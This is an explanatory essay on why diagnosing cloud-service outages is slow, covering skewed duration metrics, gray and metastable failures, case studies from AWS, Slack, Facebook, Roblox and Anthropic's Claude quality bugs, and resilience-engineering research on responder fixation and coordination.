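Real durations are just as lopsided. Bunschoten's 53 code defects had a median of 3.5 hours and a mean of 54 hours. Without the longest one, the mean was 34.6 hours. He also compared incidents that appeared soon after their cause with those that came from older faults. The means were 27.8 and 24.5 hours, but 25.1 and 11.7 without the longest incident in each group. A single incident of 1,063 hours, or 44 days, had raised the second mean enough to hide most of the difference.

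Mean time to repair comes from manufacturing, as the security news site Dark Reading explains. Physical parts wore out fairly predictably, so repair times were fairly consistent. Davidovič used incidents from Google and from other companies' status pages to test whether such a mean could reveal an improvement in software operations. *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) lists three of Davidovič's data sets, with 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents.

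In each run of the simulation, he split the incidents into two groups, shortened those in one group and compared the groups' mean durations. Nash's team repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies (Nash 2022, *Rethinking Reliability*). About a third of the time, the group with the shortened incidents still had the longer mean duration.

A larger version of the ten-incident example shows how this can happen. Suppose the team has 100 incidents a year, and each has a one-in-ten chance of lasting 10 hours and otherwise lasts 20 minutes. The team should expect ten long incidents, but seven or 13 would not be unusual, and the year's mean would then be 61 or 95 minutes. If the team then makes every incident 10 percent shorter, the expected mean falls by only 8 minutes, less than the normal variation from year to year. Despite the improvement, the next year's mean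 would be higher than this year's about 36 percent of the time.

Nash thinks the median is not a reliable measure of progress either, although extreme cases affect it less. She also calls duration "grey data", because somebody has to decide when an incident started and ended, and people decide differently. She suggests that companies that want numbers could count the people and teams involved in each incident, or the near misses that engineers catch in time, but she mostly wants them to study the incidents themselves.

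### Which incidents become public

Public collections contain only the incidents that somebody chose to write about. Cloud operators do not report every failure, and they report some only after the media notice, according to *Empirical Characterization of User Reports about Cloud Failures* (2021). They want to appear open about failures already in the news, but listing hundreds of small ones on a status page could alarm customers who don't know how to interpret the list. Gunawi and colleagues acknowledge that their collection misses short outages and favours popular services. Internal studies can be selective too. The Teams researchers left out about 35 percent of incidents because those incidents had no complete postmortem.

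This kind of selection can greatly change the median. Of the 100 incidents the team has in a year, 90 last 20 minutes and ten last 10 hours. If the team publishes a report on every long incident but on only one in ten of the short ones, it publishes 19 reports, ten of them about long incidents. The median in the published reports is then 10 hours, while the true median is 20 minutes.

Nash compared duration with severity in about 7,000 incidents from status pages and found no correlation, apart from a tiny effect at two companies. A 116-hour incident at the video company Wistia, for example, involved updating logs and didn't worry the company much. In Silicon UK, Nash says some people expected longer incidents to be worse, while others expected companies to put everyone to work on severe incidents and finish sooner. Both effects may exist and cancel each other out. Companies also assign their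 own severity ratings and may use different standards.

Companies' own targets are much shorter than the times in most public collections. GitLab aims to mitigate more than 80 percent of its severe incidents within 30 minutes. Data Center Frontier's *Google Outage Sharpens Focus on Cloud Network Reliability* quotes Google's target of "a few minutes" for diagnosis and correction, which the company missed in a network outage. Its engineers found the cause quickly, but the congested network slowed their repairs. Although targets don't measure actual times, these companies can see all of their own incidents, including the short ones that never become public, and they evidently consider minutes achievable.

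## Why do the symptoms not point to the fault?

Engineers can often diagnose a failure in minutes when the component that raises the alarm is the one at fault, but in a large system it often isn't. A fault can spread to healthy services, stay too small to set off an alarm, or start an overload that continues after the fault has gone. Automation may hide the problem for a while or make it worse, and some outages take down the tools engineers would use to investigate.

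### Spread through dependencies

A slow service can disrupt the services that call it, as the slow card lookup did in the checkout example. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) describes a similar case in a shop system that researchers use to test diagnosis tools. When the shipping service responds slowly, the delay also appears at the checkout and at the front end, the only part customers deal with.

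Repeated calls can also magnify a delay, so the service that slows down most may not be the faulty one. If the shipping service takes 0.3 seconds longer to respond and the checkout calls it ten times for each order, the checkout becomes three seconds slower. A responder who ranks services by how much they slowed down would investigate the checkout first. *DynaCausal* (2025) describes the same weakness in automated diagnosis, where methods that rely too much on how far each service deviates from normal rank the wrong service first.

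AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) describes a harder case. Kinesis processes streams of data, and many other AWS services depend on it. On 25 November 2020, AWS finished adding servers to the Kinesis front end at 3:47 AM Pacific time, and the first alarms sounded at 5:15. Each front-end server ran a separate thread, or line of work, for every other front-end server. Adding servers therefore pushed the number of threads on every server past an operating system limit, and the servers could no longer determine where to send requests.

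The engineers suspected the new servers early on and began removing them as a precaution. But old and new servers were both failing, and many of the errors seemed unrelated to the addition. AWS says the variety of errors slowed the diagnosis. By 7:51 the engineers had a short list of causes, with a memory problem at the top. Every possible repair meant restarting many thousands of servers at a few hundred an hour, and a wrong guess would have doubled the recovery time, so they kept investigating. At 9:39, 4 hours 24 minutes after the first alarms, they confirmed that the cause was the thread limit, not memory. Kinesis did not fully recover until 10:23 that night.

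### Gray failure

In a gray failure, a component's users have problems while its own health checks pass. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) credits the idea to Huang and colleagues, who introduced it in 2017 and defined it by "differential observability", a difference between what a component's users and its failure detector observe.

AWS's *Gray failures* gives the example of a system that answers three applications in 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds on average. Its alarm sounds if the overall average passes 60. The first application's average then rises to 70 milliseconds, a 40 percent increase that may make its requests time out. The overall average only rises from 53 to just under 60, so the alarm doesn't sound and automatic repair never starts.

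Slow hardware can cause long searches like this. *When Errors Become Narratives* cites a study in which Gunawi and colleagues examined 101 reports of hardware that had slowed down without failing outright. Some of those faults took hundreds of hours to diagnose.

Gray failures are especially hard to notice in AI services, because a model can give a bad answer quickly and without any error. *FailureAtlas* (2026) calls these failures silent: the service returns the code for success and passes every standard health check, but the content is wrong. In August and September 2025, three such faults affected Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's postmortem:

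- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's AI chips corrupted some output, affecting three models for between a few days and just over a week.
- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for those chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

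Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of hardware, and each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. According to InfoQ, the company wrote in its postmortem that the resulting mix of reports "didn't point to any single cause". Users suspected that Anthropic was secretly reducing quality to save capacity, which it denied. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, internal checks did not catch the faults right away, and the company identified them only after many user reports.

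According to Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), the first bug began on 5 August, but Anthropic opened the incident only in early September, about four weeks later. It announced on 12 September that it had found all the causes and deployed mitigations.

Evaluations, which are sets of test questions with known good answers, can easily miss a fault that affects few requests. If a model normally gets 80 percent of 500 fresh questions right, a bug that ruins one answer in 100 would remove about four correct answers, but chance alone typically moves the score by about nine. Engineers would learn more from the conversations that users complained about, but those are private. InfoQ reports that Anthropic promised tools for investigating users' reports "without sacrificing user privacy", which suggests that privacy rules had limited the search, though the article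 gives no estimate of how much.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from spring 2026, tracing complaints about the company's programming tool to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced how long the model reasoned by default. On 26 March it released a change with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline in quality.

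At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard to reproduce, partly by suppressing it in most sessions, and engineers took over a week to find and confirm its cause. The instruction about length caused a 3 percent drop that several weeks of testing before release missed and a broader set of evaluations later detected.

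### Metastable failure

A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after the event that started it has ended. Bronson and colleagues described the pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), using simplified versions of failures at Facebook. Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

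Overloads most commonly sustain themselves through retries. Take a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. Its callers wait one second for an answer and make up to three attempts.

1. A backup job on the same machines cuts the service's capacity to 600 requests a second. Requests now arrive faster than the service can handle them, and the queue grows by 200 a second.
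2. After three seconds, the queue holds 600 requests, which is a full second's work. New requests have to wait longer than a second, so callers give up on them and try again.
3. The service keeps working through requests that callers have already abandoned, and its answers arrive too late to be useful. Soon each of the 800 original requests produces three attempts, or 2,400 a second in total.
4. The backup job finishes and capacity returns to 1,000. The service still receives 2,400 attempts a second, so the queue stays full and the answers stay late.

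A backup of less than three seconds would have done no lasting harm. Once the overload begins, though, the service can't catch up until the original load falls below about 333 requests a second (1,000 ÷ 3). Even at 400, half the normal load, callers would send 1,200 attempts a second. After the queue empties, callers need only one attempt per request, and the service can handle 800 requests a second again.

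The late answers do as much damage as the retries. If the service answered 1,000 attempts a second on time and rejected the rest immediately, using no capacity to do so, about 42 percent of attempts would succeed even at 2,400 a second. Callers would then retry less, and the load would fall to about 1,540, then 1,180, then 940, which the service can handle.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a general formula for the load below which a service always recovers once the trigger has gone:

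stable load = normal capacity ÷ (largest increase in load × largest loss of capacity)

Both factors are multiples. In the example, the load triples and there is no further loss of capacity, so the stable load is 1,000 ÷ (3 × 1), or about 333 requests a second. The second factor matters when an overload also makes a service less efficient. At Twitter, longer queues used more memory, and programs then spent more time clearing it. If that halved the capacity in the example, the stable load would fall to about 167 requests a second. Operators rarely keep the load so low, because most of their machines would stand idle.

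This kind of failure is confusing because the usual tests are misleading. The responder's metrics show a busy service with three times the normal traffic, which looks like a rush of customers. The backup job has finished, and responders may not suspect it. If a bad release started the overload, reversing it does not help, so the responder may conclude that the release was harmless. Huang and colleagues found that many engineers still begin by fixing the trigger, probably because they think of it as the root cause.

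A search of hundreds of public incident reports found 21 that described a metastable failure, or plausibly did. Retries sustained more than half of these failures. Where the reports gave a duration, the most common range was four to ten hours. At least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. Like other public collections, this one provides little evidence about ordinary incidents.

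One of the four occurred on 20 September 2015. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* explains that the database's storage servers regularly request a list of the parts of the data they are responsible for from a central metadata service. If a server doesn't get its list in time, it stops accepting customers' requests and retries. Customers had recently adopted a feature that could double or triple a table's share of these lists. Some lists now took almost the whole time limit to prepare, and AWS was not monitoring their size closely enough to notice.

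At 2:19 AM Pacific time, a brief network disruption caused many storage servers to request their lists at once. The metadata service slowed down, requests timed out, and the servers kept retrying. The load then delayed responses to servers the disruption had not affected, and they stopped accepting requests too. By 2:37, about 55 percent of customers' requests were failing.

The engineers tried several times to add capacity, but the metadata service was too busy to process their commands. At 5:06 they decided to pause requests to it, which let them add the capacity, and by 7:10 most customers could work normally again. AWS does not say when the engineers understood the overload, so the 2 hours 47 minutes before that decision cover both the diagnosis and the failed repairs. The collapse of EC2's lease manager in October 2025 followed the same pattern.

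The recovery in 2015 also left a gray failure behind. DynamoDB's overall error rate settled between 0.15 and 0.25 percent, which AWS did not consider alarming. On Monday, customers began reporting stuck tables, and AWS realized that a few customers were getting most of the errors. If those customers made 0.4 percent of all requests, for example, an overall error rate of 0.2 percent would mean that up to half of their requests failed.

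### Automation that hides a fault or misreads it

Many services keep a reserve, such as spare machines or temporary storage, so they can continue running when something they depend on fails. The reserve delays the symptoms. When it runs out, the service fails in a way that may look unrelated to the original fault.

This happened to two services during the Kinesis outage. Cognito, which handles logins for customers' applications, stored its usage records locally while it could not send them to Kinesis. Its engineers added storage capacity, which helped at first. But the long outage triggered a bug in the storage code that blocked the login servers, and by 7:01, 1 hour 46 minutes after the first Kinesis alarms, errors had risen sharply.

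Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, was connected to the fault only indirectly. It sends metrics to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, which uses Kinesis. When CloudWatch stopped accepting most metrics, Lambda's machines kept them in memory. From 6:15 the machines ran short of memory and customers' programs began to fail. An engineer looking only at Lambda would have found a memory shortage that started an hour after the fault and two services away from it. AWS engineers relieved the shortage at 10:36, while Kinesis was still far from normal.

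Automation can also respond wrongly to an accurate measurement when its cause is unusual. Slack, the workplace messaging company, had an outage on 4 January 2021 after an overloaded AWS network hub began to drop its traffic. Slack's web servers spent more time waiting for other systems to respond, so their processor use fell. The autoscaler, which adjusts the number of servers to match demand, treated this as spare capacity and removed servers. This abruptly ended the sessions of several responders who were logged in to those servers to investigate.

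The autoscaler also measured how many of each server's worker threads were in use. That number rose as more threads sat waiting, and between 7:01 and 7:15 AM Pacific time the autoscaler tried to add 1,200 servers. The program that sets up new servers depended on the same bad network, and it ran into limits on open files and AWS use. Most of the new servers never became ready for work but still counted towards the server limit, so Slack could not simply start more.

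Besides the network problem, the responders now had a broken set-up program and many useless machines. They repaired the program at around 8:15, and by 9:15 Slack was working again, though slowly. AWS finished expanding the network hub at 10:40. During Cloudflare's outage in November 2025, automation also misled people, by alternately distributing good and bad files.

### Loss of the diagnostic tools

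Slack's responders also lost their dashboards, because the dashboards reached their databases through the overloaded hub. They could still query the databases directly, but more slowly. In three larger outages later that year, responders lost more of their tools. Facebook (2021), Roblox (2022) and AWS (2021) describe which tools failed, but none separately reports how long this delayed the responders. The times in the table are therefore upper limits.

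| Outage | Tools that failed | What the tools depended on | Time that includes the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 4 October 2021 | Investigation tools and remote access | Facebook's DNS and network | More than 5 hours, the whole outage |
| Roblox, 28–31 October 2021 | Important monitoring systems | Consul, the system at fault | 50 h 14 min, from first signs to the first successful repair |
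| AWS, 7 December 2021 | Live monitoring and deployment systems | The congested internal network | 6 h 52 min, until the network recovered |

Facebook's outage began during routine maintenance, when a command meant to check the capacity of the network between its data centres disconnected them all. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers, which were at smaller sites, were still working. However, each one stops announcing its address to the internet when it cannot reach a data centre, because that usually means its own connection is faulty. This time they all lost contact at once, so they all stopped announcing their addresses.

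*Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* describes failing DNS as the first symptom Cloudflare's engineers saw from outside, not the cause. A Facebook employee also told NBC News, in an interview quoted in The ISP Column (2021), that it looked like a DNS problem, that there was no internal tooling, and that "everyone is just sort of standing around".

Many investigation tools needed DNS, which was down, and the separate network for emergency access was down too. Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres because they could confirm the cause and restore the network only on site. Facebook had made the buildings hard to enter, and the equipment inside is hard to modify even with physical access. It still thinks the everyday security is worth a slower recovery from a rare event. NYU Tandon's *Facebook's vanishing act explained* puts the outage at more than five hours,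 but nobody has published how much of that time was spent getting engineers into the buildings.

Roblox, a gaming platform with about 50 million daily players, was down for 73 hours. Its internal services find one another through Consul, a program made by HashiCorp. At 13:37 Pacific time on 28 October, engineers noticed Consul was slow. The monitoring systems that would have helped most also relied on Consul.

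The engineers first suspected a failing machine and replaced it. Then they suspected heavy traffic and moved Consul to machines with twice as many processor cores. They also restored an earlier copy of its data, without lasting success. Next they suspected that thousands of programs were overwhelming Consul by reconnecting at once, so they spent hours reducing its use, but it slowed down again. Finally they suspected the new machines and went back to the old type, which did not help either.

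The real cause was streaming, a feature meant to make Consul more efficient. Under very heavy reading and writing, it made parts of the program wait for one another, and the more powerful machines made this worse. Roblox had been introducing streaming for months and had switched it on for an important routing service the day before the outage. The change did not look suspicious because everything had worked for a day. When the engineers turned streaming off at 15:51 on 30 October, typical write times fell from two seconds back to 0.3 seconds.

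Some of the machines that took turns leading the Consul cluster were still slow because of a second, unrelated fault. The engineers kept those machines from leading without knowing what was wrong with them. HashiCorp found in the following days that a storage library was writing a 7.8-megabyte list to disk with every 16-kilobyte entry. Both faults had slowed writes, so no single repair during the first two days could have fixed everything.

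Missing telemetry probably explains only part of this long search. Roblox says the loss severely hampered its engineers, but the decisive evidence came from debug logs and processor measurements that did not depend on Consul's health. The engineers began studying these closely only after about 36 hours, when they stopped looking for what was overloading Consul and examined its internal workings. They spent the remaining day on recovery. Even during recovery, Roblox's automation treated a broken machine as an empty one and repeatedly assigned work to it.

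AWS's outage in December 2021 began at 7:30 AM Pacific time, when an automatic increase in capacity set off a surge of connections from its internal network. The surge overwhelmed the devices that link this network to the main one, and retries kept them overloaded. Live monitoring data travelled over the same network, so operators turned to logs. They saw DNS errors there and moved DNS traffic elsewhere, finishing at 9:28. The DNS errors stopped and several services improved, but the congestion remained because DNS traffic had added to the load but was not its source.

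The operators still had no live monitoring, and their systems for deploying changes were affected too. They also worked slowly on purpose to avoid breaking the many customer systems that were running normally. Congestion had eased considerably by 1:34 PM and ended at 2:22 PM.

Removing one such dependency does not rule out others. CloudWatch lost or delayed metrics in 2015 because it relied on DynamoDB, in 2020 because it relied on Kinesis, and in 2021 because of a problem with AWS's internal network. After the first two outages, AWS announced changes to make CloudWatch less dependent on the service that had failed.

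An AI assistant is another dependency of this kind for responders who rely on it. If its model runs in the failing cloud region, they lose it during the outage. Google's service for running AI models, for example, was the last product to recover from the June 2025 outage. An AI company that uses its own model to investigate faults in its servers has the same problem. A degraded model may be more dangerous than one that is down, because its answers still look normal. Anthropic's log of the 2025 bugs lists Claude Code, which engineers use for technical work, among the affected products. None of these outage reports mentions responders losing an AI assistant, so this risk is inferred from how the systems depend on each other.

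### What better telemetry would reveal

Complete traces would make most dependency failures much easier to follow, but traces often have gaps. *Backstitch* (2026) examined 1,133 services in one company's system and classified 673 of them (59.4 percent) as having at least one break, where a call no longer carries the information that connects it to the original request. The trace ends there, and the call looks like the start of a new request. The broken call is often far from the code that needs repair.

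Programs written by AI may have even weaker telemetry. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026) injected faults into services that coding agents had written, and at most 13.99 percent of the faults became visible. The services produced logs, but these rarely included the name of the failing dependency or the type of failure. In one case, a server's clock was wrong and the log contained only ordinary requests and success codes.

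For gray failures, operators need measurements from each user's side as well as overall averages. In AWS's example, a separate alarm for the first application would have caught its slowdown immediately. The quality of an AI model's answers is harder to measure, because someone has to define a good answer and then test enough answers against that definition. Anthropic has promised more sensitive evaluations in more places, but they could still miss a fault that affects one answer in 1,000.

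A count of retries would quickly expose a metastable failure in progress. A responder who sees 800 first attempts and 1,600 retries a second knows that there is no rush of customers. The count gives little warning beforehand, because on a normal day the service handles its 800 requests a second with hardly any retries. Brooker points out that retries look beneficial at everyday error rates, even though they increase the risk of collapse. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models, simulations and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable.

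Reserves are easier to monitor if engineers know which ones matter. An alarm on the number of threads could have warned the Kinesis team before the system reached its limit, and an alarm on the length of the lists could have warned the DynamoDB team. AWS added both kinds of monitoring after the outages. But a large system has many such limits, and engineers often don't learn which ones matter until the system hits them.

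Collecting every metric doesn't solve this either. *Efficient Fault Localization in a Cloud Stack Using End-to-End Application Service Topology* (2025) reports that Netflix exposes about 2 million metrics and Uber about 500 million, and that large amounts of data can mislead because unrelated measurements often change together. If one in 100,000 of Uber's metrics looked abnormal by chance at a given moment, engineers would have 5,000 false leads.

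When an outage disables the diagnostic tools, diagnosis depends on where the telemetry is stored and how engineers reach it. Roblox has since separated its telemetry from the systems it monitors. Even with perfect records of the failed command, Facebook's engineers would still have needed someone to enter a data centre before they could act.

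## How do engineers search for the cause, and what slows them?

In a difficult incident, engineers usually test and reject several explanations while changing the system to limit the harm. Outage reports leave out most of this work. Researchers in resilience engineering, the study of how people keep complex systems working, have reconstructed it from chat logs, interviews and time spent working alongside response teams. They trace much of the delay to limits on what responders can see and know, and to the effort of finding and briefing colleagues during the emergency.

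### Searching while limiting the damage

David Woods of Ohio State University developed his account of diagnosis in fields such as nuclear power and spaceflight, long before anyone applied it to cloud services. *Hard Problems We Handle in Incidents* (Allspaw, 2021) reproduces a version from a 1991 NASA memorandum. In this account, an operator notices unexpected behaviour and starts looking for an explanation. Meanwhile, the operator puts the system into a safer state, acts on the best explanation so far and watches what happens. If the result doesn't fit that explanation, the operator continues the search with the new evidence.

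In 1992, Cook and colleagues described an example from heart surgery. A pump controlled the flow of a drug that lowers blood pressure. A closed valve was blocking the drug, so the pump sounded an alarm, and a doctor opened the valve. Because of the way the staff had assembled the equipment, the drug then ran freely. The pump's sensor counted drops and could not detect a continuous stream, so the alarm again indicated that nothing was flowing. As the patient's blood pressure fell, the doctors switched the pump off. This didn't stop the drug, but they ruled out the pump as the cause because it appeared to be off. They gave the patient other drugs to raise the blood pressure, which was the right treatment, and only later noticed that the drug bag was empty. The patient suffered no lasting harm.

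In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook calls every such action a gamble, because people must act before they can know the outcome. After an accident, observers criticize the gambles that failed and forget that the successful ones were gambles too.

*Winter storm STELLA*, a report by the research group SNAFUcatchers, shows that software engineers face the same pressure. Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University formed the group. About 20 people met in New York in March 2017, during the snowstorm the report is named after, and a team from each company presented an incident.

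After one team changed the instructions for building a single test server, an automatic updater began installing an incompatible version of Apache, a program that serves web pages, on several hundred machines. The updates ran in stages ten minutes apart, so servers kept failing while engineers estimated how many more they could lose before the site went down. The site stayed up partly because the updaters on a few servers were already broken. The engineers recognized the problem quickly and could restart the failed programs, but undoing all the effects took several hours. Some of their monitoring tools also ran on Apache and had failed with it.

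The workshop's engineers considered it much riskier to act without knowing the cause, since a repair for one problem can create another. But waiting is also risky, because if an incident goes on long enough, managers may move the whole service to a backup site, and that move may be irreversible. SNAFUcatchers suggest that some repairs that look reckless in hindsight were attempts to fix the problem before managers made that move.

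### What engineers can see and know

Engineers see running software only as text and graphs on a screen, so they work out what the machines are doing from a mental model, their own idea of how the system works. Every engineer's model is incomplete, differs from those of colleagues, and goes out of date as the system changes. The workshop report calls this Woods' theorem: the more complex a system becomes, the less accurate any one person's model of it will be. The theorem is an observation rather than a mathematical result, but all three incidents discussed at the workshop fit it. In each, experts discovered a connection between parts of their own system that they had not known about or had not thought important.

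In one of these incidents, a system of several servers was extremely slow to start. Even listing the files in a folder took minutes. The engineers examined the main server, the other servers and the network and found nothing unusual. They switched to a backup server, which worked well at first but then slowed down too, and they began preparing for a major outage.

The trouble came from Logstash, a program that received log records from the main server. It had almost stopped accepting them, so the records piled up on the server. An auditing tool on the server recorded every command the engineers typed. Each command had to wait while this tool tried and failed to write to the blocked log, so the investigation slowed the system further. When the engineers shut down Logstash, the server started normally. They had looked for a cause in the server and the network, and only late in the response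 did they consider that a program receiving the server's output could hold it up.

People can also know a fact and fail to think of it in time. Sarter and Woods found in 1994 that some pilots could explain relevant facts about their cockpit automation in a debriefing but had not been able to use them in flight. Training that only tests what engineers can recite would not reveal this problem.

In all three workshop incidents, the engineers relied heavily on simple typed commands and raw logs, although their companies had sophisticated monitoring. Companies usually set up monitoring for problems they expect, but the hardest incidents are the unexpected ones. AWS's engineers also used a simple command to discover that the DynamoDB addresses were missing.

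Engineers who look closely at a system will find faults unrelated to the incident, which makes the search harder. Cook argues that complex systems always contain many small flaws and keep running despite them. In the third workshop incident, a service that builds and tests software stopped responding. The engineers found a few dead machines and deleted them, but the problem continued. A tired responder could easily have stopped searching after finding those machines, because the fault was real.

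### Rules of thumb

Responders can't test every possible cause, so they need a way to choose which to test. Allspaw's thesis, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (2015), examines how engineers did this during an incident at Etsy, an online marketplace. On 4 December 2014, in the busy weeks before Christmas, the part of the homepage that showed shoppers personalized items stopped working. The first reports came at 1:06 PM, according to *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), a summary of the thesis. Eight engineers took part in the response, which lasted until about 2:30. They switched off the page's sidebar and later restored it, according to J. Paul Reed's slides about the case.

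Allspaw traced the engineers' reasoning and identified three rules of thumb for diagnosis:

- Look for a recent software change that coincides with the problem.
- If no change fits, consider anything that might have contributed.
- Among those possibilities, start with the one that comes to mind most easily, because it resembles either a recent incident or an old one that was hard to diagnose.

He also found that when the engineers changed software to end the problem, they trusted a colleague's review more than automated tests, and sometimes skipped the tests.

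Engineers who start with whatever cause comes to mind save time if the new incident resembles an old one. Otherwise they search in the wrong direction, as Cloudflare's engineers did when recent attacks made them suspect another. One incident can show that engineers use these rules of thumb, but not how often the rules lead them to the cause.

Grayson (2019), in *Approaching Overload*, looked more closely at how a group's explanations change. She chose four incidents supplied by members of SNAFUcatchers, all hard to diagnose and involving an overload. She marked each event, explanation and repair in the chat logs and plotted them on a timeline, separating tentative ideas from those the engineers acted on. The charts showed that engineers corrected their mental models as they worked. They also had trouble connecting a symptom in one part of the system with a cause in a distant part, because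 their tools mostly reported that a single measurement had crossed a limit.

Engineers also dealt with the overloads differently from the automation. Both can drop work, do it less thoroughly, bring in more resources or postpone work to a quieter time. The automation mostly used the first two or three of these, while the engineers used all four and handled what the automation did not.

Chat logs contain only what people typed, so they may omit an idea that an engineer considered and rejected a minute later. Engineers therefore probably considered more explanations than Grayson's charts show. She suggests a tool that would track the explanations under discussion and prompt responders to consider others.

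### Fixation

Psychologists call it fixation when people hold on to an explanation or a course of action despite evidence that should change it. De Keyser and Woods described three forms in 1990. In "this and nothing else", people keep repeating the same check or repair, although it isn't working. In "everything but that", they jump from one idea to another without ever considering the right one. In "everything is OK", they explain away signs that something is wrong. The original explanation is usually sensible given what people knew at the start, but they fail to revise it when the evidence changes.

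Fixation is harder to recognize than to define. The long search at Roblox resembles "everything but that", yet the engineers gave up each explanation when the repair based on it failed. They held on longer to the assumption behind most of these explanations, that something was overloading Consul. It is hard to judge from outside whether they should have dropped it sooner because, as Cook points out, people who know how an accident ended overestimate how obvious the clues were at the time.

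*Alarm initiated activities* (Stanton, 1994) describes laboratory experiments in which Moray and Rotenberg recorded people's eye movements as they managed faults in an industrial process. People busy with one fault would not act on another, and they looked at a fault many times before doing anything about it. Moray and Rotenberg thought the most likely reason was that people wanted to finish the first problem before starting the next. In an incident with two faults, a responder could therefore see evidence of the second and still not act on it.

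Intermittent symptoms encourage fixation because they make useless repairs look successful. If a service works half the time at random, a useless repair will appear to work half the time. After three useless repairs, there is an 87.5 percent chance that at least one has appeared to work (1 − 0.5³). Checking each repair three times, far enough apart for the service to have changed in between, reduces the chance that a useless one passes every check to one in eight, but responders may feel they don't have time for this.

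The engineers at the workshop had seen such false recoveries. A restart seemed to fix the service that builds software, but then the same alarm went off again. In the Logstash incident, the backup server worked well just long enough to make the main server look like the cause.

A coincidence can mislead even someone who reasons correctly. Suppose a responder thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an attacker caused an outage. Then a separate system fails, which the responder believes is ten times as likely during an attack. The estimated chance of an attack should rise to about 71 percent (odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4). If the second failure was an accident, the responder has become much more confident for no good reason. Something is always broken at a large operator, so two unrelated failures at once are less surprising than they seem, and the responder's factor of ten may be far too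 high. The unrelated network fault during the DynamoDB outage misled AWS's responders in a similar way.

A person who has not been part of the search can often break a fixation. Woods and colleagues found in 1987 that breaking one usually took someone with a fresh point of view. *Treating uncertainty as a first-class concern* (2023) describes a later study in which Watts-Englert and Woods compared two space shuttle missions that ran into unexpected problems. NASA's teams used a process that brought different specialists' views into the discussion in the successful mission, but not in the one that ended in tragedy. Two missions differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the process affected the outcome.

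### Finding and briefing the right people

Bringing in more experts takes time, because somebody has to find and brief them. They usually join after the first attempts have failed, so they need to know how the problem first appeared, what colleagues have already checked and what each attempted repair did. Only the people working on the problem can tell them, and they must stop work to do so. Without this briefing, the newcomers may repeat old checks or undo a repair.

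Finding the right team can take even longer. Suppose each team takes 10 minutes to answer a call and another 20 to show that its own service is healthy. If responders try three wrong teams in turn, they don't call the right one until 90 minutes into the search. If they called all four at once, the right team would start after 10 minutes, but responders would have to brief four teams, and some of those teams might report unrelated flaws in their own services.

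Responders often know whom to call only because they have worked together before. *Adaptive Tactics in Software Operations* examines four incidents through chat logs, monitoring records and interviews. In all four, the first responders needed more people to restore the system and found them through experience and personal relationships. They asked for help with diagnosis and repair, for approval, or for someone to check their work. One tactic for getting a quick answer was to send a "scary" graph. A new employee who understands the software just as well might still take much longer to find help.

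The problem is worse when the other team works for a different company. In the build-service incident, the engineers came to suspect a message system that an outside provider ran. The control panel showed it as healthy, and the provider assured them it was not the cause. The engineers moved to a new copy anyway, and that ended the trouble.

Laura Maguire studied these coordination problems in the most detail. She spent two summers working beside IBM's response teams, as she explains in *Controlling the Cognitive Costs of Coordination During Incident Response* (2019). Several hundred people could be following an incident in a single chat channel, which helped them anticipate when the responders would need them but distracted the responders. The responders sometimes moved to a private channel to concentrate, but everyone else then lost track of the search.

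The pace of the response makes the search harder. In one outage, users began reporting errors at 9:22 AM. In less than seven minutes, the responders had proposed eight explanations and ruled out five. Within ten minutes, ten people were working on the problem, and they had contacted 4,700 users and the support teams of three other services. Someone who joined then and read the chat from the beginning would have had to work out which explanations were still open.

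Many companies have one person, the incident commander, direct everyone else, a practice they took from the emergency services. Maguire (2020), in *The Secret Lives of SREs*, reports on 62 incident responses at four organizations and argues that this practice can slow the response. The commander must follow the technical details closely enough to make decisions and also keep track of who is doing what. One person can do both in a slow or familiar incident, but when the situation changes quickly, people end up waiting for the commander. Maguire drew this conclusion from observation and did not compare similar incidents with and without a commander, so it is a reason to watch for the bottleneck but not to abolish the role.

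### When a checklist is enough

Many incidents don't require this much thought. When a disk is filling up or a program has stopped, a responder may be able to follow a runbook, a written procedure for a known problem. Responders can also ask what changed, which can lead them straight to a release they can reverse. Reversing a release is the most common remedy at Microsoft Teams.

Industrial operators work in a similar way. Stanton found that control-room engineers often tried to clear an alarm with a quick fix, even when they thought it needed investigation, and searched for the cause only if the fix failed. In his example, a pump overheats while filling a tank. The operator can stop the pump and fill the tank through another pipe without learning why the pump overheated.

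The resilience researchers accept much of this. SNAFUcatchers say that the first people to respond to a problem resolve it in most cases. Cook writes that keeping a system safe often means just choosing a well-rehearsed routine, and Allspaw's first rule is to ask what changed. But the workshop report warns that a checklist that seems clear in the office can be useless or misleading in a real incident, though it gives no figures for how often this happens.

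Good procedures can fail when several problems occur at once. In 1993, Fischer and colleagues watched airline crews fly a simulated flight. The crews had written instructions for each problem, but the less effective ones still fell behind because they paid too little attention to how the problems affected one another.

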